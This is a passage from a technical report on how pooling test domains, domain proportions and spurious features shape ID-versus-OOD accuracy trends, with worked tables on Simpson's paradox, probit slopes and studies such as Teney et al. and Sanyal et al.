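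The weights are all positive, so if the second model is worse in every domain, every bracket is negative and the sum is too. A model with fewer correct answers at each site has fewer in total, and since both models are tested on the same number of examples, its pooled accuracy is lower. This reasoning fails in the drug example because the two columns contain different people, with 30 men taking the drug and only 10 going without.

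The same holds for slopes. By the averaging rule, the pooled slope b on plain axes is a weighted average of the domain slopes. Replacing every domain slope by the largest one can't lower this average, and replacing every one by the smallest can't raise it, so

smallest domain slope ≤ b ≤ largest domain slope

Under the same conditions as the averaging rule, b cannot exceed the largest domain slope, so if all the domain slopes are negative, b is negative too. Masking is still possible, because a few negative slopes need not make the average negative.

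Decision theorists call this kind of reasoning the sure-thing principle. Leonard Savage introduced it in 1954. It holds that if you would prefer one act to another whether or not some event occurs, you should prefer it without knowing whether the event occurs. Pearl (2016), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, restates it for populations. An action that makes an outcome more likely in each subpopulation also makes it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the relative sizes of the subpopulations. Pearl notes that the derivation relies on a weighted average with the same weights under both actions. For accuracy trends, the action is swapping one model for another, the outcome is a correct answer, and the subpopulations are the domains. Swapping models doesn't change the proportions of forest and meadow photos, so the proviso holds.

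Outside a fixed test set, the proviso can fail. Suppose a hospital installs a better tumour classifier and other clinics respond by sending it their most difficult cases. The classifier could be more accurate than the old one on both easy and difficult cases, and the hospital's overall accuracy could still drop.

The proviso also fails if the groups depend on the model. A researcher might split the test set by each model's own confidence:

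| | Confident | Unsure | All 1,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 475 of 500 (95%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 775 (77.5%) |
| Model 2 | 744 of 800 (93%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 854 (85.4%) |

Model 2 is less accurate in both groups but more accurate overall, even though both models were tested on the same photos. The groups contain different photos for each model, so they aren't domains in the sense of this report. Pearl describes a related effect, the "Will Rogers phenomenon", in which moving people between groups can raise both averages without changing anybody. The name comes from a joke about migrants from Oklahoma who raised the average intelligence of both Oklahoma and California.

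### What survives on probit axes

A higher accuracy always has a higher probit value, so a model that is worse in every domain is also lower on a pooled probit plot. However, as the previous section showed, the pooled slope on the probit scale is no longer an average of the domain slopes, so it can lie outside their range.

Medical statisticians know the same effect from the odds ratio, which compares the odds of success with and without a treatment. If the treated and untreated groups have the same mix of patients, the difference between their overall success rates always lies between the smallest and largest differences in the subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this is not true of the logarithm of the odds ratio, and cites an example by Sander Greenland in which the odds ratio is the same in every subgroup but only half as large in the pooled data. It uses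 the term "amalgamation paradox" for any case where a pooled association is stronger or weaker than in every subgroup. This is broader than Simpson's paradox because it includes cases where the direction of the association doesn't change.

With enough scatter, a fitted probit slope can even change sign. Here are four models evaluated on a test set with two domains of equal size.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Plain slope | Probit slope |
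|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 69.1% | 84.1% | 93.3% | 97.7% | | |
| Domain 1 | 99.9% | 50.0% | 84.0% | 99.4% | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Domain 2 | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Pool | 75.5% | 50.5% | 67.0% | 74.7% | −0.04 | +0.07 |

On plain axes all three slopes are negative, as they must be. On probit axes the pooled slope is positive, although both domain slopes are negative. The fall in Domain 1 comes mostly from the step between 99.9% and 99.4%, which is long on the probit scale but shrinks once pooling with Domain 2 lowers both values to about 75%. These points are too scattered to draw a conclusion from. If accuracy falls from each model to the next in every domain, it also falls in the pool, and every fitted slope is negative on either scale.

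### Models tested on different mixtures

A true reversal is possible when the domains are weighted differently for different models. Suppose a test covers easy and hard data, and researchers test model A mostly on the hard data and model B mostly on the easy data.

| | Easy | Hard | Share of easy data | Pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 20% | 66.0% |
| Model B | 88% | 55% | 80% | 81.4% |

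Model A is better on both kinds of data, but its pooled accuracy is 15.4 points lower. If half of each model's examples had been easy, A would have scored 75% and B 71.5%.

The gap of 15.4 points splits into two parts. With A's mixture held fixed, replacing A by B changes accuracy by 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−5) = −4.4 points. Moving B from A's mixture to its own shifts 60% of the examples from hard to easy, where B is 33 points better, and this adds 0.6 × 33 = 19.8 points. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, derive the same split for continuous trends in data about online behaviour. In the notation used here,

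change in pooled accuracy = sum of (weight × change in domain accuracy) + sum of (domain accuracy × change in weight)

If accuracy falls in every domain, the first sum is negative, so pooled accuracy can rise only if the second sum is positive. Alipourfard and colleagues derive two necessary conditions from this. The mixture must change along the horizontal axis, and the outcome must differ between the groups. In their example of Reddit comments, the average comment gets shorter over time, even though comments get longer within each group of users who joined in the same year. This happens because early members write longer comments and make up a shrinking share of the total. An ordinary accuracy trend doesn't meet the first condition, because models with 70% and 90% ID accuracy are tested on the same share of forest photos.

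The weights could differ between models if a plot combined results from separate publications, with one model tested on all the scans and another tested without the blurred ones. They could also differ if each model were scored only on the examples it managed to process. If models with higher ID accuracy also had easier tests, the pooled trend could rise while the trend within every domain fell.

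How much the two mixtures must differ for B to overtake A depends on the accuracies. A scores 66% with 20% easy data, and B overtakes it once more than a third of B's examples are easy. If A were more accurate on hard data than B is on easy data, no pair of mixtures could put B ahead, because a pooled accuracy always lies between the lowest and highest domain accuracies.

Giving all models the same domain weights undoes a reversal of this kind. The University of Pennsylvania page does the same for the six Berkeley departments, weighting each department by its total number of male and female applicants and applying those weights to both sexes. The adjusted admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women, compared with 45% and 30% before adjustment.

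### Scores that give each model its own weights

Accuracy has the same denominator for every model, the number of examples, but some other scores do not. In *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study scores that divide one sum by another, as used to train and test language-processing systems. Training usually improves the average of a score computed on single examples or small batches, while researchers judge the finished system by one score over the whole data set. Yuan and colleagues call the gap between the two "Simpson's bias". Accuracy has no such gap because each example adds exactly 1 to the denominator. Precision (the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct), F1 and BLEU (a score for machine translation) can all have one.

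Their most striking result is about the Dice score, which combines precision with the share of true positives found. If you compute it on one example at a time and average the results, you get

1 − (share of wrong answers) / (1 + γ)

where γ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The average depends only on the share of wrong answers. Training for it therefore amounts to training for accuracy, whatever the value of γ, even though people choose the Dice score because accuracy is a poor guide when positive examples are rare.

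Yuan and colleagues describe a gap between two ways of scoring one model, which is not itself a reversal between domains. But the cause of that gap also matters for accuracy trends. Pooled precision is an average of the domain precisions, weighted by each domain's share of the model's positive predictions, so the weights can differ between models. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans, 400 of which show a tumour.

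| Correct tumour predictions | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95 of 100 (95%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 335 of 500 (67.0%) |
| Model 2 | 368 of 400 (92%) | 55 of 100 (55%) | 423 of 500 (84.6%) |

Model 2 has lower precision at both hospitals but much higher precision in the pool, even though both models saw exactly the same scans. F1 has the same weakness because its denominator includes the model's positive predictions. The macro F1 scores that Miller and colleagues used for the animal photos of iWildCam-WILDS can therefore reverse, even though accuracy on the same photos cannot. Recall by itself cannot reverse because its denominator, the number of positive examples, is the same for every model.

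### One line through all model–domain pairs

Sometimes each domain has ID test data of its own, so a model has a separate ID accuracy for each domain. A researcher could then plot one point for every combination of model and domain and fit a single line through all of them. Suppose three models have these accuracies:

| | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain 1 | 60%, 62%, 64% | 50%, 49%, 48% | −0.5 |
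| Domain 2 | 80%, 82%, 84% | 70%, 69%, 68% | −0.5 |
| All six points | | | +0.96 |

In both domains, a model that is two points better on ID data is one point worse on OOD data. The line through all six data points still rises steeply because both ID and OOD accuracies are about 20 points higher in Domain 2 than in Domain 1.

To see where the 0.96 comes from, split the least-squares formula into a part within the domains and a part between them. The slope of a fitted line is a sum of products divided by a sum of squares. For each point, the product is the distance of its ID accuracy from the mean ID accuracy times the distance of its OOD accuracy from the mean OOD accuracy, and the square is that of the ID distance alone. Each distance from the overall mean is the distance from the domain's own mean plus the distance of the domain's mean from the overall mean. When we add up over all points,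 the cross terms cancel, which leaves

total sum = sum within domains + sum between domains

for the products and for the squares. The overall means here are 72% and 59%, and the domain means are 62% and 49% in Domain 1 and 82% and 69% in Domain 2.

| | Sum of squares (ID) | Sum of products | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within domains | 2 × (4 + 0 + 4) = 16 | 2 × (−2 + 0 − 2) = −8 | −0.5 |
| Between domains | 6 × 10² = 600 | 6 × 10 × 10 = 600 | 1 |
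| Total | 616 | 592 | 0.96 |

With W for the within-domain sum of squares and B for the between-domain sum, the rule is

overall slope = (W × within slope + B × between slope) / (W + B)

The between slope has 600/616 of the weight, or 97%, so the overall line almost entirely reflects how easy domains differ from hard ones. It shows very little about how better models differ from worse ones, which is what an accuracy trend is meant to measure.

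Even a small gap between the domains can make the overall trend misleading. With the same slopes, the overall line would be flat if the domains' mean accuracies differed by 2.3 points, and would rise at any larger gap. The overall line can also be misleading when it fits the points closely. The line through the six points has an R² of 0.94 because most of the variation in OOD accuracy lies between the domains.

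Averaging each model's scores over the two domains before plotting solves the problem. With equal weights, the three models have ID accuracies of 70%, 72% and 74% and OOD accuracies of 60%, 59% and 58%, so the slope is −0.5. Plotting every combination of model and domain is also safe if each model has the same ID accuracy in every domain and every model appears in every domain. All domains then have the same mean ID accuracy, so B is zero and the overall slope is the plain average of the domain slopes. If some models are missing from some domains, B may no longer be zero and a reversal is possible again.

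### When the label fits

A misleading pooled trend is a case of Simpson's paradox when it runs opposite to the trend in every domain. On plain axes, this happens only if the models faced different mixtures of domains, the score weighted the domains differently for each model, or the line ran through separate points for each domain. On probit axes, it can also happen when the models are heavily scattered.

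When every model is tested on the same examples and pooled accuracy rises while accuracy in one or more domains falls, calling the trend Simpson's paradox overstates the problem. A model with higher pooled accuracy than another must beat it in at least one domain, whereas Simpson's paradox would allow it to be worse in all of them. The label also suggests the wrong fix. Giving every model the same domain weights removes a reversal caused by different mixtures of domains, but here the weights are already the same, and only the results for each domain can reveal the decline.

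Usage varies, so a paper that calls a masked trend Simpson's paradox hasn't necessarily made an arithmetic mistake. Alipourfard and colleagues define the paradox strictly, as a trend that disappears or reverses in every subgroup, but their search method is looser because real data are noisy. It fits one line to the whole data set and one to each subgroup, treats slopes that aren't statistically significant as zero, and reports a paradox if the sign of the overall slope differs from the average sign of the subgroup slopes. Each subgroup counts equally in that average, regardless of size. Suppose six small camera sites with 5% of the photos each have a slope of −0.5, and four large sites with 17.5% each have a slope of 1. The pooled slope is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55, but accuracy falls at most of the sites, so the method would report a paradox if all the slopes were significant. Under the strict definition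 this is masking, because accuracy still rises at the four large sites.

Pearl also narrows the term, calling the arithmetic "Simpson's reversal" and keeping "paradox" for the surprise people feel when they read the numbers as statements about cause and effect. Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding* (2024), find the distinction well motivated but object to making causation part of the definition. On either view, there can be a paradox only if the pooled trend reverses in every part, which doesn't happen with accuracy on a shared set of examples.

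## Why do domains have different slopes, and why are some negative?

A domain's slope depends on how the shift changes the features that the models use. If the shift weakens all of these features in the same proportion, accuracy in the domain still rises with ID accuracy, but less steeply. If it weakens or reverses one feature and leaves the others unchanged, models that gained ID accuracy by using that feature do worse in the domain, and the slope can be negative. The slope also depends on which models are plotted, so the same domain can have a rising trend in one study and a falling trend in another.

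### Shifts that rescale everything

The theorem about two clouds of points mentioned in the previous sections gives a straight probit line with a positive slope. In its model, by Miller and colleagues, each example is a list of d numbers, called features. Half of the examples have the label +1 and half −1. The features of the +1 class scatter around a centre μ and those of the −1 class around −μ, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every feature. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts the class from the sign of the total.

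Write v for the classifier's list of weights, ‖v‖ for its length and v·μ for the sum of the products of v and μ. For an example of the +1 class, the total follows a bell curve with mean v·μ and standard deviation σ‖v‖. The classifier is right when the total is positive, so its ID accuracy is Φ(z) with

z = v·μ / (σ‖v‖)

The shift replaces the centre μ by αμ + βΔ and the noise σ by γσ. Here α, β and γ are positive numbers, and Δ is a direction drawn at random. The probit value of OOD accuracy becomes

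(α/γ) × z + (β/(γσ)) × v·Δ/‖v‖

The first term is a straight line in z with slope α/γ. The second depends on the angle between the weights and the random direction. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so this term is small. According to the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ its size is at most

(β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Miller and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 features, α = 0.7, β = 0.5 and γ = 1, so the predicted slope was 0.7. If σ is 1, the theorem implies that a classifier has a 95% chance of lying within 0.004 probit units of the line, or less than 0.2 percentage points. With 100 features, the limit would be 0.14 units, which can be more than 5 points. In the simulation, two standard linear methods followed the predicted line, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem doesn't cover.

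If each domain in a shifted test set has its own α and γ, ordinary differences between hospitals are enough to produce unequal slopes. One hospital's scanner might produce fainter signs of disease (α = 0.7, γ = 1), another's might produce fainter signs and more noise (α = 0.6, γ = 1.5), and a third's might be sharper than the training hospitals' scanners (α = 1.2, γ = 1). The slopes are then 0.7, 0.4 and 1.2, and a model with 97.7% ID accuracy would score about 91.9%, 78.8% and 99.2%. But every slope is positive, because α and γ are positive.

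### Exceptions to the straight line

Miller and colleagues give three changes to the theoretical model under which the linear trend no longer holds. One is to the covariance of the data, which describes how widely each feature varies and how the features vary together. In the basic model, all features are equally noisy. If they aren't, adding the same amount of noise to each feature hurts some classifiers far more than others.

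For example, suppose feature A has a signal of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, while feature B has a signal of 0.15 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A shift then adds more noise.

| | ID accuracy | Same added noise on both features (1) | Added noise in proportion (1 on A, 0.1 on B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using only A | 84.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Model using only B | 93.3% | 55.9% | 85.6% |

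Equal noise swamps the faint feature B and reverses the order of the models. Proportional noise keeps the order because it divides both models' probit values by √2. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, where the trend was much tighter for noise with the same covariance as the images than for ordinary Gaussian noise.

Another exception is a shift that someone chooses with knowledge of the models. If Δ points directly against a model's weights, the second term no longer shrinks as the number of features grows. With the numbers from the simulation and σ = 1, a model with 84.1% ID accuracy would score 57.9% instead of 75.8%. Something similar can happen without an adversary, because training steers models towards whatever predicts the label in the training data, and a new hospital or camera site may differ in those features. The theorem's assumption that the shift's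 direction is independent of the weights would then fail.

If the extra data used in pretraining contain information about Δ, pretrained models may lie above the line that other models follow. Miller and colleagues conjecture that this explains why pretraining on ImageNet changed the trend for animal photos but not for satellite images. ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which may help with unfamiliar camera traps, whereas satellite images are always taken from above. If the conjecture is right, pretraining probably helps more at some camera sites than at others, and each site's slope would depend on how many pretrained models are in the plot.

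### A feature that stops working

Two features are enough to produce a falling trend. Suppose a classifier has to tell bobcats from other animals. Body shape is a stable feature, with a signal of 1 in every domain. Daylight is a spurious feature, with a signal of 1 in the training data and ρ in a given domain. At ρ = 0.5 daylight is half as informative as in training, at ρ = 0 it carries no information, and at ρ = −1 bobcats appear at night as reliably as they did by day in training. Both features have independent noise with standard deviation 1.

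The classifier gives body shape the weight cos θ and daylight the weight sin θ. At θ = 0° it ignores daylight, and at 45° it uses both features equally. The weighted sum has a signal of cos θ + ρ sin θ. Its noise still has a standard deviation of 1, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1. So

accuracy = Φ(cos θ + ρ sin θ)

and ID accuracy is the same formula with ρ = 1.

| Angle θ | ID accuracy | Domain with ρ = 0.5 | Domain with ρ = 0 | Domain with ρ = −1 |
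|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 15° | 89.0% | 86.3% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| 30° | 91.4% | 86.8% | 80.7% | 64.3% |
| 45° | 92.1% | 85.6% | 76.0% | 50.0% |

As θ goes from 0° to 45°, accuracy rises by 8 points ID and by 1.4 points in the domain with ρ = 0.5, but falls by 34 points in the reversed domain. At 45°, the classifier does no better than chance in the reversed domain because the two features cancel exactly. Training pushes models toward 45° because that angle gives the highest ID accuracy.

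In the domain with ρ = 0.5, accuracy rises until tan θ = ρ, at about 27°, and then falls. Beyond that angle, relying more on daylight lowers accuracy in this domain but still raises it on ID data. *Accuracy on the Curve* reports broadly similar bends in real data.

A feature can therefore do harm without reversing, if it becomes weaker than the weight that the models give it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an example from a 2019 study of chest X-rays. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs picked up on chest tubes, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. Patients who haven't been treated yet have no tube, so a model that relied on it could miss their condition. This case is closer to ρ = 0 than to ρ = −1. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) names artefacts of how hospitals stain slides or collect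 samples as a possible equivalent for the tumour patches of Camelyon17.

Researchers can easily build full reversals on purpose. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits coloured so that the colour predicts the label. In one common version, colour and label agree strongly in two domains, called +90% and +80%, and disagree in a third, called −90%. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that baseline methods kept high accuracy in the first two domains and did poorly in the third.

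### The slope depends on the models too

The models in the last table differ only in θ, which sets how they divide their weight between the two features. Models can also differ in how well they extract both features. Suppose every model has θ = 20°, but models differ in s, the strength of their signal relative to the noise. A model's accuracy is then Φ(s × (cos θ + ρ sin θ)).

| Signal strength s | ID accuracy | Domain with ρ = −1 |
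|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.9% | 61.7% |
| 1.0 | 90.0% | 72.5% |
| 1.5 | 97.3% | 81.5% |

The reversed domain now has a rising trend. Its probit slope is (cos 20° − sin 20°) / (cos 20° + sin 20°), or about 0.47, and the points lie exactly on a straight line. The domain is unchanged from the previous table, where its trend fell steeply.

Despite the rise, relying on daylight can reduce accuracy. At s = 1, a model that ignored daylight would score 84.1% in the reversed domain instead of 72.5%. This loss isn't visible in the plot because all the models in the table rely on daylight to the same degree. This weakens the argument from section 1 that a rising trend is evidence that spurious features do little harm. The trend could rise because the models avoid such features, because the domains don't disturb those features, or because all the models use them equally.

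Real collections of models vary in both ways at once. To see which kind of variation wins, write a for the part of a model's ID probit value that comes from the stable feature and c for the part that comes from the spurious one. The ID value is a + c, and the value in the fully reversed domain is a − c. The least-squares slope on the probit scale is then

slope = (variance of a − variance of c) / variance of (a + c)

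where the variances are across the models. The slope is negative if the models differ more in their use of the spurious feature than in their use of the stable one. For example, if a has a standard deviation of 0.3, c has one of 0.2 and the two are unrelated, the slope is (0.09 − 0.04) / 0.13, or about +0.38. Swap the two standard deviations and it is −0.38.

So, in the same domain, a study that varies the size of the training set or the network might find a rising trend while a study that varies which features the models use finds a falling one, and both could be right.

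### Falling trends in real data

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) set out to vary the choice of features. They tested mainly on Camelyon17, the tumour data set on which Miller and colleagues had found only a loose trend. Its OOD test patches all come from one hospital, so any falling trend occurs within a single domain.

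They started with ten image networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. They froze every layer except the last, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction, and retrained that layer with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 classifiers. They also repeated the retraining with a method that trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and adds a penalty when two copies respond to the same features, which pushes the copies to rely on different ones. This gave another 24,000 classifiers.

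Among the ordinary classifiers from a single starting network, more passes through the data tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower accuracy at the new hospital. Their ID accuracies varied little, and for some starting networks the pattern is visible only in enlarged plots. The more varied classifiers showed the pattern over a wider range of ID accuracies, and some had higher OOD accuracy and lower ID accuracy than any ordinary one. In several plots, OOD accuracy first rises with ID accuracy and then falls, as in the domain with ρ = 0.5 above.

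Teney and colleagues then removed most of this variation from their results. They kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted the models from all ten starting networks together. The falling trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal ID accuracies and widely spread OOD accuracies. The starting networks differ in their overall accuracy at the new hospital, and these differences hide the smaller ones among models trained from the same network. Pooling has the same effect here as it did on the line through all model–domain pairs in the previous section, with groups of models in place of domains.

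They also tried five other data sets, using standard training methods without the diversity penalty. They ran each experiment with ten seeds and plotted the accuracy after every pass through the data.

| Data set | Task | ID–OOD pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Two classes of bird, with the link between bird and background reversed in the test data | Clear trade-off |
| WildTime-arXiv | 172 categories of preprint abstracts, from a different period | Clear trade-off |
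| CivilComments | Toxic or harmless comments | Trade-off when the whole network is retrained, minimal when only the last layer is |
| WildTime-Yearbook | Portraits from a different period, male or female | Mostly rising, with a small trade-off at the top |
| WildTime-MIMIC-Readmission | Hospital records from a different period | Mostly rising |

Waterbirds is an artificial data set built to contain a reversed background. For Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is accuracy in the worst-performing group (in Waterbirds, one combination of bird and background), not pooled accuracy. These two results therefore describe hard parts of a test set, and a pooled plot of the same models might look different.

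Teney and colleagues also prove that a trade-off between ID and OOD performance can arise even when the spurious correlation doesn't reverse. In their example, a spurious feature equals the target plus some noise, and only the amount of noise differs between ID and OOD data. Adding the feature to a linear model always lowers the ID error. If the noise changes enough, adding the feature also raises the OOD error, because its weight was fitted to the noise level in the ID data.

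### Wrong labels in the training data

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that a spurious feature alone may not make a trend fall. In one experiment, they used satellite photos from five world regions and gave 90% of the training images a fixed pairing of region and label. They also added label noise with probability 0.5, so a large share of the training labels could be wrong. They trained about 400 networks of different kinds and widths and tested them on the original, later photos.

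| Wrong labels in training | Networks fit every training label | ID–OOD trend |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Falling |
| Yes | No, for example because training stopped early | Rising, but weaker than without wrong labels |
| No | Yes | Rising |

Removing the link between region and label while keeping the wrong labels left a correlation of almost zero. The falling trend appeared only when the data had both wrong labels and the spurious feature, and the networks had memorised the wrong labels. In coloured MNIST, the trend was rising when the share of wrong labels was low and falling when it was high.

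Sanyal and colleagues argue that a network can fit wrong labels only by giving weight to features that don't truly predict the label, which they call nuisance features. This does little harm on ID data, but a shift in the nuisance features can then change many predictions. More training data can make the problem worse. In a simulation with one useful feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because they contained more wrong labels to memorise. Without wrong labels, both accuracies rose.

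In the two-feature model, networks trained on clean labels may differ mainly in signal strength, while networks that memorise wrong labels may also differ in how much weight they give to unreliable features. That would explain why the spurious feature alone didn't make the trend fall.

The theory behind the simulation has a demanding condition, that the shift must on average push against the weights the model has learned. Sanyal and colleagues ensured this by building each shift from the trained model's own weights, so that every nuisance feature moved in the direction that hurts that model. Miller and colleagues had already listed a similar case, a shift chosen with knowledge of the models, as an exception. When Sanyal and colleagues turned the shift away from the weights, the falling trend became a rising one as the angle approached 90°. A random shift in many dimensions is almost perpendicular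 to the weights, so the two theories agree here. The satellite experiment is more relevant to real domains, because its test photos were not designed to make the networks fail.

### What a rising benchmark can test

If domains with a harmful shift tend to break the rising trend, then a benchmark with a tight rising trend may not contain such a shift. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and report that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. (Salaudeen and colleagues look for opposite trends inside a benchmark in a different paper, the one on aggregation.) An earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that the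 spurious correlation must reverse, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. In the two-feature model, these cases correspond to a negative ρ and a ρ smaller than tan θ.

Their audit of leading benchmarks found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call such benchmarks "misspecified", meaning that a model can use every correlation in the training data, including the unreliable ones, and still do well on the OOD set. Researchers can learn little about spurious features from a rising line on these benchmarks, because using those features doesn't lower a model's OOD accuracy. According to Stanford HAI, the data sets came from two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, and the team also found spurious correlations in CivilComments. The team recommends testing for spurious features on benchmarks without accuracy on the line, and warns that averages across data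 sets can hide important differences.

The earlier example with θ = 20° complicates this reasoning. The spurious feature was fully reversed and lowered every model's accuracy, yet the trend was a perfectly straight, rising line. A benchmark containing that domain would be a good test of whether a model uses daylight, but a plot of models that all use it equally wouldn't show this. A rising line can therefore come from a benchmark that doesn't test for spurious features or from a collection of models that are too alike. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to add models that use the suspected feature much less, for instance by training them on data in which it doesn't predict the label.

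### Do falling trends need unusual models or shifts?

One objection to this evidence is that falling trends appear only when researchers look for them. Teney and colleagues discuss a large study in which Florian Wenzel and colleagues retrained many kinds of pretrained network on a range of data sets. The study found rising trends, vertical and horizontal lines, and clouds without a trend, but no trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy. Others have argued that real benchmarks contain only mild shifts. On this view, falling trends come from artificial data, a high rate of wrong labels or training methods that few people use.

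The usual experiments are badly suited to finding falling trends. Different kinds of network often learn similar features, so varying the architecture may add less variety than it seems to. Studies also tend to train every model for a fixed time and discard those with lower ID accuracy, even though those models might do better under shift. Teney and colleagues cite a benchmark paper that reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, but all of its methods had reached 98–99% ID accuracy, a range so narrow that a trend in either direction would have been hard to see.

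The diversity penalty also wasn't essential to the pattern. It made the pattern clearer on Camelyon17, but ordinary classifiers showed it there too, and the trade-offs on the other data sets came from standard methods. The shifts between hospitals and between time periods occurred in the real world.

The reply doesn't establish how common falling trends are. Teney and colleagues say that the frequency is difficult to estimate, and their most detailed analysis covers only one data set. Two of their five other data sets showed mostly rising trends. The satellite experiment needed many wrong labels and a deliberately strengthened link between region and label. Results for whole benchmarks can't show how often trends fall within single domains, because a benchmark may have a mild shift overall even if a small domain in it has a severe one.

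Whether a collection of models counts as unusual depends on what the trend will be used for. A hospital choosing between five commercial classifiers needs the slope across classifiers like those five. If they differ mainly in how much data their developers had, a rising trend may be useful to the hospital even if all five rely on the same staining artefact. A researcher who wants to know whether such artefacts matter needs models that rely on them to different degrees, so the varied classifiers of Teney and colleagues are more informative than a large set of similar networks.

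## How do the proportions of domains in a test set change the conclusion?

Changing the proportions of domains in a test set can change whether an accuracy trend rises or falls and which of two models scores higher, even if every model's accuracy in each domain stays the same. On untransformed axes, the pooled slope is the average of the domain slopes weighted by these proportions, so accidents of data collection that change the proportions can also change the slope.

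In the camera example, the forest supplied 100 of the 1,000 photos, and the pooled slope was 0.81. Suppose the forest camera had run for much longer and taken 1,800 photos, while the meadow and the riverbank still supplied 600 and 300. The pooled slope would then be

(600 × 1.05 + 300 × 0.80 − 1,800 × 0.60) / 2,700 = −0.08

The models and their accuracy at each site are unchanged, but the aggregate trend now falls slightly because one camera had a better battery and contributed more images to the test set.

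Each domain's share of a test set often reflects how much material the builders could collect. A large hospital supplies more scans than a small one, and a subject that already has many exam questions supplies more of them. In *Dual Exam* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry out tasks, nearly half of the 1,088 items concern the physical world and a tenth are scientific. The paper says these weights "reflect inventory counts, not domain importance".

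### A majority, a minority and 500 models

The experiments in *Accuracy on the Curve* isolate the effect of proportions. Each data set has two domains. Most of the training data come from one of them, the majority domain, and the ID test set has the same mixture. The OOD test set contains the same two domains in equal shares. If the majority has a 90% share in training, and M and m are a model's accuracies in the majority and minority domains, then

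ID accuracy = 0.9M + 0.1m

OOD accuracy = 0.5M + 0.5m

The researchers trained 500 models on each of six data sets. They combined five network architectures, five learning rates (the size of each training step), five batch sizes (the number of images per step) and four training durations, from 1 to 25 passes through the data. All 500 started from networks pretrained on ImageNet.

In three of the data sets, the domain predicts the label in the training data, while in the other three, one domain is just rarer. The basic design is a 90/10 split, but the actual shares vary.

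| Data set | Task | Domains | Training data | Minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors, outdoors | 88% of cats indoors, 88% of dogs outdoors | Strongly curved |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 80% of each type on its own background | Strongly curved |
| Modified-CIFAR4 V1 | Moves by air or land | Vehicles, animals | 90% of air images are planes, 90% of land images are horses | Strongly curved |
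| PACS | Seven classes | Photos, cartoons | 67% photos, 33% cartoons | Slightly curved |
| OfficeHome | 65 classes | Product pictures, clip art | 83% product pictures, 17% clip art | Slightly curved |
| Modified-CIFAR4 V2 | Moves by air or land | Vehicles, animals | 90% vehicles, 10% animals | Slightly curved |

The models lie close to a single curve, the moon shape mentioned earlier, which is roughly a parabola. In the three data sets where the domain predicts the label, the curve has a turning point. On one side of it, minority accuracy falls as majority accuracy rises, and on the other side both rise. These data sets still gave curves on the probit scale, while the other three gave straight lines.

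The curve appeared across different architectures and training durations. It also appeared on Modified-CIFAR4 V1 for networks without pretraining, and on MetaShift for three training methods that aim to make models robust to shifts. When the researchers trained models on equal numbers of cartoons, photos and sketches from PACS, the three accuracies still followed a curve, so unequal shares in training weren't necessary.

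To test whether the link between domain (vehicle or animal) and label (air or land) causes the bend, the researchers built four versions of the Modified-CIFAR4 V1 training set that differed only in the strength of that link. Each version had 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals, with 5,000 images per label. The test images were the same for all four versions, and the curve bent more as the link became stronger. Because the domain shares and the test set stayed fixed, this is good evidence that the link itself contributes to the bend.

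In a simulation, simple linear classifiers trained on artificial data produced a curve of the same shape, but it disappeared once training had converged because accuracy reached 100% in both domains. In the image experiments, the curve appeared among models with the same number of training passes, including the longest-trained ones. The simulated curve may therefore have a different cause.

### Class proportions inside a domain

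A domain is a mixture of classes, and this alone can make accuracy rise in one domain and fall in another. Suppose half of the photos show cats and half show dogs, with 88% of the cats indoors and 88% of the dogs outdoors. If each domain keeps its mix of classes in the test set, the indoor test photos are 88% cats and the outdoor ones are 12% cats.

| | Cats right | Dogs right | Indoors | Outdoors |
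|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 80% | 80% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 65% | 87.0% | 68.0% |

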